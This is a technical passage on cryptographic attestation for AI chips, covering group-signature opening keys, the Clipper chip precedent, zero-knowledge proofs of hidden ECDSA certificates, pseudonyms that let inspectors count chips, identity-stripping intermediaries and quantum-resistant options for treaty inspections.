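A split opening key also divides power between two authorities, but its holders have to cooperate to open each signature, whereas one token covers all signatures with the same label. Signatures are moderate in size, at 3,636 bits (about 455 bytes) in Emura and colleagues' more efficient scheme. That figure is for a security level of 80 bits, well below the 128 bits that designers usually aim for now. Emura and colleagues also assume that an honest party generates all the keys, including the members' signing keys. Rival governments would need a version without this assumption.

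### An inspectorate that issues the certificates

An inspectorate could avoid group signatures altogether by running its own Privacy CA and looking up chips in its records.

Having the inspectorate issue certificates to chips requires only ordinary signatures, but it gives the inspectorate more information and power than an opener has. Every request for a certificate would show the inspectorate that a chip was about to serve somebody. The inspectorate could also stop certifying a company's chips, which would prevent that company from attesting to its customers. An opener can stay offline until there is something to investigate.

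| Method | What the authority can find out | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|
| Opener | Which chip made any signature | The same power over every signature, if the thief gets the whole key |
| Linking authority or converter | Which signatures came from the same chip | The same links, but not the chip's identity |
| Tracing secret | Which signatures came from one known chip | The ability to follow that chip |
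| Opener and admitter | Which chips signed an approved message | Little from either key alone, everything from both |
| Inspectorate's Privacy CA | Which chip received each temporary key | The identity of every chip in the stolen records |

### Login devices and phones

Some devices already hide their identity from most relying parties and reveal it to a few. Makers of security keys for website logins commonly give the same attestation key to every device in a batch of 100,000 or more, so a website can check a device's model without learning which device it is. This fits the aims of W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the current version of the login standard, which prevents one website from detecting a user's credentials for another.

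Employers, however, may want staff to use only the security keys that the company issued. The FIDO Alliance's (2026) protocol between computers and security keys therefore includes "enterprise attestation", which uniquely identifies the device. The computer has to request it specifically, and a device that offers it must support a command for turning it on. The maker can build a list of websites allowed to receive it into the device, or the employer can control which websites receive it through the computers it manages.

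Enterprise attestation is in use and seems likely to remain. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Client to Authenticator Protocol v2.3.1* (2026), a later working draft, still includes it. SecurityInfoWatch's *HID Introduces Enterprise Attestation to Strengthen Passkey Device Trust* reports that HID, a maker of smart cards and security keys, offers it across its range.

Android phones have a similar division between anonymous and identifying attestation. Manufacturers originally shared attestation keys among large batches of phones, so one leaked key could stop a whole batch from attesting. Newer phones instead get short-lived keys that Google's servers certify, with different keys for different apps. Google says it has separated the servers so that the one that identifies the phone doesn't receive the keys the phone will use. This is much like a Privacy CA, but without the records that would let someone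 trace a phone later. An employer's phone-management software can also ask the hardware to attest to the phone's serial number, but ordinary apps can't.

These devices and AMD's server processors, which have both chip-specific and shared keys, show that one piece of hardware can support both kinds of attestation. But in the login and phone examples, the party asking for the identity usually owns the device. An inspector doesn't own the chips she checks, and the owner may not want to identify them. A law would have to require that chips respond to an inspector's identity request, and treat any chip that doesn't respond as missing.

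Having separate modes also doesn't help identify who made earlier signatures. An employer that turns on enterprise attestation today learns nothing about who made last year's batch attestations. This protects users, but it wouldn't help the investigators trace the smuggler's old attestation.

### The Clipper chip

An opening key works on old signatures as well as new ones, which is both its advantage and its main danger. Customers and rivals can store attestations for years and, if the key ever leaks, identify the chip behind each one, estimate fleet sizes, and see which chips have moved. Replacing the key protects only later signatures. Because one key can expose all of this, spies and criminals have a strong reason to steal it.

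Wei (2004) objects in *Tracing-by-Linking Group Signatures* that an opener also has an unnecessary power to trace people without proper cause. This might be the hardest problem between rival states, since neither would want the other to be able to identify its chips secretly.

The United States once tried to build a comparable key into hardware. In April 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with legal authority listen. Each chip had its own key, which the government split into two parts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology held one and a division of the Treasury held the other.

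At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number, the key for that call encrypted with the chip's own key, and a 16-bit checksum. Investigators could read the serial number using a key common to all the chips, then ask the two agencies for their parts of the chip's own key. With both parts, they could recover the key for the call.

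In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the encryption without giving investigators access. The receiving chip accepted any block with a valid checksum, and the 16-bit checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. This took about 42 minutes on average with the device Blaze tested. The call would still be encrypted, but the block would contain nothing useful to investigators.

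A group signature avoids this flaw because the relying party checks a proof that the encrypted identity is correct, and guessing a valid proof is practically impossible. Civil liberties groups also objected to Clipper because the government would hold everyone's keys, and foreign customers had little reason to buy telephones that American agencies could unlock. Dividing the keys between two agencies did little to reassure either group, because both agencies belonged to the same government. The chip sold poorly, and the plan ended within a few years.

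An opener for AI chips would expose less than Clipper did, because it would reveal which chip signed a statement, not what anyone said or computed. Clipper was also voluntary, so people with something to hide could use other encryption. If attestation to inspectors were compulsory, an operator that avoided it would have chips missing from the count. Custody of the key would still be a problem, and a harder one when the holders are rival states.

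### Limits on the opening key

Split keys can work better between rivals than they did for Clipper. If the United States and China each held a necessary share, neither could open a signature in secret, and they would be less likely to collude than two agencies of one government. But either could also block an investigation into its own companies. Giving a third share to a neutral body, and letting any two shares open a signature, would remove this veto, but then either country could work with that body to open signatures without the other country's consent.

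The holders could also agree to respond only to requests entered in a log that they can all read. *On Publicly Verifiable Tokens in Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening* (Watanabe and Emura, 2026) shows how anyone could check that an admitter's token works for the message it names, which would let an admitter demonstrate that it generated its published tokens honestly. But a log of valid tokens can't prove that the admitter never issued another one privately, so operators have to rely on at least one necessary holder refusing unlogged requests.

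Deleting old keys is the best way to keep old records from becoming readable. The holders could create a new opening key every three months and delete each one after about a year. A thief who stole every remaining key could identify only about the last year's signatures. Outsiders can't verify that a single opener has deleted its key, but if two countries each hold one share of the key and both shares are needed, either country can make the key useless by deleting its own share.

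The same deletion would end legitimate investigations, and a country could delete its share early to protect itself. A treaty would have to require countries to keep their shares long enough to catch smuggling but not so long that a theft does too much damage. Message-dependent opening allows more selective deletion. Emura and colleagues note that an admitter with no more messages to approve can erase its secret, and the opener can still investigate the messages the admitter has already approved.

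Governments could instead delay opening until the information had lost most of its commercial value. *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening Directly Imply Timed-Release Encryption* (Imura and Emura, 2025) connects these signatures with encryption that nobody can read before a set time. If each signature were labelled with a month, the admitter could wait two years before issuing that month's token. The delay would protect a company's current business but would be too long for an inspector who needed to stop a training run in progress.

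### When pseudonyms are enough

For routine inspections, an opener adds risk without much benefit. Inspectors can already use pseudonyms under their reserved basename to count chips, detect duplicates and choose chips for spot checks, without a master key that someone could steal.

Breaking some rules can also expose the offender without an opener. In Wei's scheme, no authority can identify a member who signs only once per event, but a second signature for the same event reveals the member. The certificate limit in k-times anonymous authentication works on the same principle.

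Operators can answer some of an inspector's later questions themselves. Diaz and Lehmann's *Group Signatures with User-Controlled and Sequential Linkability* describes a scheme in which signers can later link signatures that were unlinkable when they made them. A signer can also prove that the linked set includes all its signatures from a given period, in the right order. An inspector could therefore ask for one chip's complete record for March without being able to read its records for other months.

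The inspectorate may not need an opener even to trace the smuggler's attestation, if the chips support EPID's signature list. The inspectorate could add that attestation to the list, then ask every registered chip to sign under the reserved basename. Only the chip that made the listed attestation would fail, and the operators would know about the search.

If the chip had already left the country, all the remaining chips would pass. The inspectorate would then know that the attestation came from a missing chip or one that was never on its list. An opener could identify the chip, and the issuer's records might help show who last had it.

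## Can anonymity be added to chips that already carry identity keys?

The GPUs and server processors already in data centres can't make group signatures. They sign with ordinary methods such as ECDSA, usually under a key that identifies the chip. Faz-Hernández et al. (2021) faced the same problem with security keys for website logins and expected that changing the installed devices would take years.

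Operators may be able to add anonymity without replacing their chips. A chip could use its identity key once to join a group and sign anonymously from then on. Software outside the chip could prove that the chip has a valid certificate without revealing the certificate. Or an intermediary could check the report that identifies the chip and give the customer a result that leaves out the chip's identity.

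These measures don't help if the customer can ask the chip for a report that identifies it. AMD's processors have settings that prevent this, but customers who use NVIDIA's GPUs for confidential computing receive the certificates that identify the chips. The Trusted Computing Group notes that newer accelerators encrypt their traffic into the customer's virtual machine, which keeps the cloud operator's software out. The virtual machine relies on the certificate to confirm that it is connected to a real GPU, so NVIDIA would probably have to change its firmware and driver before an operator could withhold the certificate.

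### Using the identity key once

In the TPM's join protocol, the issuer sends an encrypted challenge because a TPM's identity key may only be able to decrypt. *Citizen Electronic Identities using TPM 2.0* (2014) explains that this key, called the Endorsement Key, was a decryption key in TPM 1.2, while TPM 2.0 also allows a signing key. AI chips' identity keys already sign, so joining could be simpler. The chip would pick a secret f and use its identity key to sign gᶠ together with the issuer's challenge and the chip's firmware measurements. The issuer would then check the chip's certificate, confirm that it hasn't already given this identity key a credential, and issue one for f.

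The silicon probably wouldn't have to change. In DAA, the chip only has to raise a few points to secret powers, and the host and the relying party do the rest of the computation. But the chip's maker has to write firmware that does this arithmetic, keeps the secret f inside the chip, and uses f only to sign true statements about the chip.

The issuer must accept gᶠ only from new firmware that is known to generate f itself. Otherwise, an operator could choose f on an ordinary computer and have the chip sign gᶠ as if it were a challenge. The signature would be valid, and the computer could then produce anonymous attestations even after the operator had sold the chip. Intel's processors ran the EPID joining protocol in a special enclave, which is a precedent for generating f in protected software.

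Intel's and AMD's chip-specific keys change with the firmware's security version, so relying parties can reject a key stolen through an old flaw. If f changed in the same way, the chip would have to join again after every update that changed the security version. Its pseudonyms would change too, so to an inspector it would look as if an old chip had vanished and a new one had appeared. If f stayed the same, a flaw in one firmware version could expose it permanently. As a compromise, all credentials could expire on the same date. Every chip would then join again with a new f, and the inspectorate would make a new list.

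### Proving that a certificate exists

Leaving the certificate out of a report isn't enough to hide the chip, because an ECDSA signature gives away the public key that verifies it. In slightly simplified form, the signature satisfies

Kᶻ = gᵃ × Q

Here Q is the chip's public key, and K is a point the chip creates for this signature. The number z comes from the signature, and a comes from K and the signed message.

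For example, let g be 2 and keep only remainders after division by 23. If Q is 13, K is 9, a is 3 and z is 2, both sides leave 12. Someone who sees the signature knows all of these values except Q. Since gᵃ is 8, they can recover Q by dividing 12 by 8. The result is 13, because 8 × 13 = 104, which leaves 12.

To hide the chip, software has to keep the signature secret as well as the certificate. It can do this by proving in zero knowledge:

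*The prover knows a certificate that leads back to the maker's root key, and a signature on this report that the public key in the certificate verifies.*

Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google proved a similar statement about digital driving licences in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024). The licensing authority signs the holder's details and the phone's public key, and the phone signs a challenge. The proof shows that both signatures are valid, that the authority hasn't revoked the licence, and that the holder is old enough. On a Pixel 6 Pro, proving took 1.17 seconds and checking took 0.68 seconds. *Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones* (Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) gives more recent figures of 500 milliseconds and 300 KB per proof.

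Frigo and shelat write all the checks as a circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications that gives zero only if every check passes. The prover runs a protocol called sumcheck, which would convince a verifier that the result is zero. Instead of revealing the record of that protocol, the prover commits to it, then uses a second kind of proof, called Ligero, to show that a verifier would have accepted it. This is faster than proving the whole circuit directly because the record is much smaller than the circuit.

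Most of the computation goes into reading the licence's data format. Chip certificates use a different format, X.509, so they would need a new circuit, which the published tools don't make easy to write.

Microsoft's Crescent, by Paquin, Policharla and Zaverucha, does most of its computation in advance. Preparing a driving licence took 140 seconds on a workstation, but this is needed only once, and each later use takes about a second. That would suit a chip whose certificate seldom changes. However, Crescent needs public parameters of up to 1.1 GB, and users have to trust whoever generates them.

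*zk-X509* (Bak, 2026) proves statements about X.509 certificates so that people can register on a blockchain using government-issued certificates. The system runs an ordinary certificate-checking program on a simulated processor and proves that the program ran correctly. This is more flexible than a purpose-built circuit, but much slower. A proof for a certificate signed directly by the root took about five minutes on an Apple M1 processor, and Bak estimates it would take one to two minutes with a GPU.

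| What the program checks | Steps on the simulated processor |
|---|---|
| Three signatures on the P-256 curve | 11.8 million |
| Three RSA-2048 signatures | 17.4 million |
| The same RSA signatures and a revocation list with one entry | 23.2 million |
| Three signatures on the P-384 curve | 47.8 million |

Intel's server processors use P-256, but AMD's processors and NVIDIA's GPUs use P-384. At the speed of Bak's P-256 test, a P-384 proof would take about 20 minutes. Longer certificate chains and revocation lists would add to that time.

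A slow proof could still be practical if a chip needed only one for each rental. As in DAA, the report could contain a temporary key, and the proof would show that a genuine chip had signed the report. The customer could then use the temporary key for the rest of the rental.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose a similar proof for servers. It would show that a server's certificate chain belongs to an approved set without revealing the chain, and could do the same for Intel's PPID, an identifier unique to each processor. A customer could then confirm that a server was on a register of known machines without learning which one it was. They haven't built this part of their design.

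A large approved set can make the anonymity look better than it is. Bak gives the example of a register that accepts certificates from South Korea, Estonia and Germany, with about 67 million holders in total. Someone who guessed that an anonymous user was German would be right 68% of the time. A cloud customer already knows which company it is renting from, so proving that a GPU is one of a million hides it only among that company's GPUs.

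### A smaller proof

Much of the work in these proofs is rechecking the maker's certificate each time. An issuer could check it once and give the chip's owner a credential designed for zero-knowledge proofs. Each time, software would then prove that the issuer had certified some public key and that the matching private key had just signed the relying party's challenge. The chip would still sign with ECDSA, so this method combines joining a group with proving a hidden signature.

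Lehmann and Zacharakis designed this for phones, whose security chips can make ordinary ECDSA signatures but not anonymous ones. The challenge is public, so the proof doesn't have to cover hashing a secret message. The prover can also reveal K, since the phone uses it only once. The prover then only has to prove that it knows a z satisfying Kᶻ = gᵃ × Q, without revealing Q.

A circuit that raises K to a secret power has to allow for every possible value of that power. Lehmann and Zacharakis avoid this with a variation on Schnorr's protocol. Let Z = Kᶻ, where z is the secret power. The prover picks a random r, commits to R = Kʳ, receives a challenge c, and answers with s = cz + r. The circuit then only has to check that Kˢ = Zᶜ × R. Both s and c are public, so the steps are fixed, and the circuit needs about half as many curve operations.

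Another difficulty is that the credential and the phone's signature use different elliptic curves, with arithmetic based on different primes. The proof can either simulate one kind of arithmetic using the other or transfer the hidden values to a third curve that suits the signature. Lehmann and Zacharakis measured three designs.

| Design | Proof size | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
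| Circuit on a third curve | 1.46 KB | 344 ms | 54 ms |
| Circuit that imitates the phone's arithmetic | 3.2 KB | 2.6 s | Negligible |
| Schnorr-type proofs without a circuit | 172 KB | 356 ms | 680 ms |

The smallest proof depends on a non-standard curve. The proof without a circuit uses the same curve but relies on simpler, better-understood methods.

AI chips would need some adjustments because they sign a whole report, not just a challenge. If the report contains a serial number, the proof has to hide that field and show that the report was hashed correctly, which makes the circuit larger. AMD's option to fill the chip ID with zeros would avoid this.

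### The trap in hashing the public key

These proofs can hide a chip's identity, but an inspector also needs to count chips. One apparent solution is for each proof to include a pseudonym made by hashing the chip's public key with a basename. A chip would always get the same pseudonym for a given basename, and the hash can't be reversed to recover the key.

But anyone with a list of public keys can hash each one with the same basename and look for a match. An ordinary computer would do this for a million chips in seconds. The maker has such a list, and a customer may have kept the certificates of chips it rented. Bak warns of the same attack on people, whose certificates are on file at banks and government websites.

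Only the chip should be able to compute its pseudonym, so the calculation has to involve a secret. In Bak's system, the user's device signs a fixed text that names the service, and the pseudonym is a hash of that signature. The zero-knowledge proof confirms that the signature is valid without revealing it. Someone with only the public key can't produce the signature, so they can't compute the pseudonym.

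This works only if the device always produces the same signature for the same text. Bak assumes it does, because a standard version of ECDSA derives K from the private key and the message. But many devices pick K at random, and checking the signature doesn't show which method the device used. The operator of a chip that picks K at random could have it sign the inspectorate's text 1,000 times and get 1,000 valid pseudonyms. Even when K is derived from the key and message, anyone can turn an ECDSA signature into a second valid one by changing the sign of one of its numbers, so the proof must accept only one of the two.

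Attestation reports also include firmware measurements, so a firmware update would change the report the chip signs, and therefore its pseudonym, even if K stayed the same. A customer could also get the chip's inspection pseudonym by sending it the inspectorate's text as a challenge, as with a TPM's basenames.

New firmware could solve all of this. It would derive a single f from a secret set at the factory, sign gᶠ once with the identity key, and compute DAA pseudonyms from f. Software could then prove that a hidden certificate leads to the key that signed gᶠ, and that the pseudonym comes from the same f. Someone with a list of certificates, or even gᶠ, couldn't match either to the pseudonym. This would remove the need for an issuer, but the firmware would be almost the same as the firmware for joining a group. Without new firmware, software can make an existing chip anonymous but can't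 reliably make it countable.

### An intermediary that removes the name

An intermediary could receive the report that identifies the chip, check it, and pass on only the result. The Privacy CA did this for TPMs. NVIDIA's attestation service comes close, because it replaces the GPU's certificate with a token, but the versions described earlier still include an identifier that appears to be unique to the GPU. NVIDIA could remove that identifier, or make it different for each customer, by changing the service without changing the chip.

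Someone other than the chipmaker can be the intermediary. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the company vouches for networking chips such as ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 and supplies their approved measurements, so others can build their own verifiers.

A cloud operator could be the intermediary for its own customers. The Trusted Computing Group points out that operators can check things customers can't, such as whether a device came through the expected supply chain and is in the expected data centre. It also warns that a software fingerprint the customer can't interpret gives little assurance if a state has compelled the operator to run altered software. An inspector couldn't use the operator as her intermediary, because the operator is the party she is checking.

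The result must also describe the chip the customer is using. Rezabek and colleagues describe attacks that combine valid attestations from different machines, and removing the chips' identities makes such a mismatch harder to notice. To prevent mismatches, the chip's report should include the key for the customer's connection, and the intermediary should copy that key into its result.

The intermediary's records are the main weakness, as they were for the Privacy CA. Europe's planned digital identity wallet has the same problem. According to slides by Lehmann, its issuer gives each user a batch of one-time credentials, each with a different key. Websites can't link these credentials, but the issuer can. Lehmann also calls the arrangement expensive and cumbersome. An intermediary for AI chips could certify a month's temporary keys at once, so it wouldn't have to be online for every attestation,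 but it would still know which chip had which keys.

*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun and Wood, 2026), a draft for an internet standard, describes credentials that even the issuer can't trace. A client can use one credential up to a fixed number of times, and nobody can link those uses to each other or to the moment of issue. An intermediary could check a chip's named report on the first of the month and issue a credential for 720 uses, which it could not then trace. However, checking a credential requires the issuer's secret key, so customers would have to send each one back to the intermediary. Unless firmware protected the credential, an operator could also copy it to another computer and keep using it after the chip had left.

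Another way to limit record-keeping is to run the intermediary's software in a confidential virtual machine, so that customers and operators can check that it deletes the names. But Rezabek and colleagues cite physical attacks costing less than $1,000 against such machines, so both sides would have to trust the intermediary's host not to open the server.

### Signatures for a quantum computer

A large quantum computer could break the mathematics behind ECDSA, DAA and EPID. Makers can prevent forged attestations by changing signature methods in time, but no later update would protect the anonymity of signatures already recorded. A registry that must protect commercial secrets for ten years therefore needs quantum-resistant anonymity ten years before such a computer exists.

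Ordinary quantum-resistant signatures are already available. In *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*, D'Onghia and Lioy (2026) compare the methods selected by the US standards agency NIST. ML-DSA and FN-DSA use lattices, and SLH-DSA uses hash functions. The paper cites a test in which FN-DSA was more efficient for remote attestation than ML-DSA's predecessor and ECDSA. But FN-DSA needs floating-point hardware that some small chips lack, and NIST hadn't yet published the FN-DSA standard.

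Anonymous signatures are much larger, unless they give up quantum resistance.

| Method | Hides the signer | Size | Resists quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FN-DSA | No | 666–1,280 bytes | Yes |
| ML-DSA | No | 2,420–4,627 bytes | Yes |
| SLH-DSA | No | 7,856–49,856 bytes | Yes |
| Lehmann and Zacharakis's smallest proof | Yes | 1.46 KB | No |
| Frigo and shelat's proof | Yes | About 300 KB | The proof does, but the ECDSA signatures inside it don't |

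Frigo and shelat's proof relies on hash functions, so a recorded proof should stay anonymous even if somebody later builds a quantum computer. A quantum computer could still forge the ECDSA signatures that the proof checks. Preventing this would require chips that sign with ML-DSA and a new proof circuit to check those signatures. The existing ECDSA-based proof is already 65 to 124 times the size of an ML-DSA signature. Generating it takes about half a second on a phone, whereas a server processor can make an ML-DSA signature in well under a millisecond.

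Lattice-based anonymous schemes are at an earlier stage. According to Song and colleagues, the first lattice version of k-times authentication was inefficient and showed only that such a scheme was possible in theory. Their version reduces the data users must send, but each proof still has to cover more hidden data as the group grows. An ML-DSA signature, by contrast, stays the same size however many chips there are.

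Someone with a quantum computer and a list of public keys could compute each private key, reproduce the fixed signature in Bak's system, and find the matching pseudonym. A safer pseudonym would be a hash of the basename and a secret that has no public key. Proving that the secret belonged to a registered chip would then require another hash-based or lattice-based proof.

Chips already sold may be unable to switch fully to quantum-resistant protection. D'Onghia and Lioy stress that this protection has to start with the first code that runs at startup. If that code is in read-only memory and accepts only firmware signed with an older method, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge an update, which could then misuse any newer keys the chip held. For future chips, they recommend hash-based signatures for startup code, because the underlying mathematics is better understood, and the ability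 to switch methods for signing attestations.

| Route | Changes to the chip | Who must be trusted, besides the chipmaker | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join with the identity key, then sign anonymously | Probably no new silicon, but new firmware to hold f and sign with it | The issuer, to admit each chip only once | TPMs and Intel's SGX have used it, but current AI chips don't |
| Prove a hidden certificate and signature | No new silicon. Firmware may have to withhold the certificate from customers, and stable pseudonyms need new firmware | Nobody for Frigo and shelat's method. Crescent needs trustworthy parameters | Works for digital driving licences, proposed for servers |
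| Certify the key once, then prove a hidden signature | Same as for a hidden certificate | The issuer, to certify only genuine chips | Prototype for phones |
| Have an intermediary remove the name | No new silicon. Firmware may have to withhold the certificate from customers | The intermediary, to check honestly and keep its records secret | Closest to use, since similar services already check chips |
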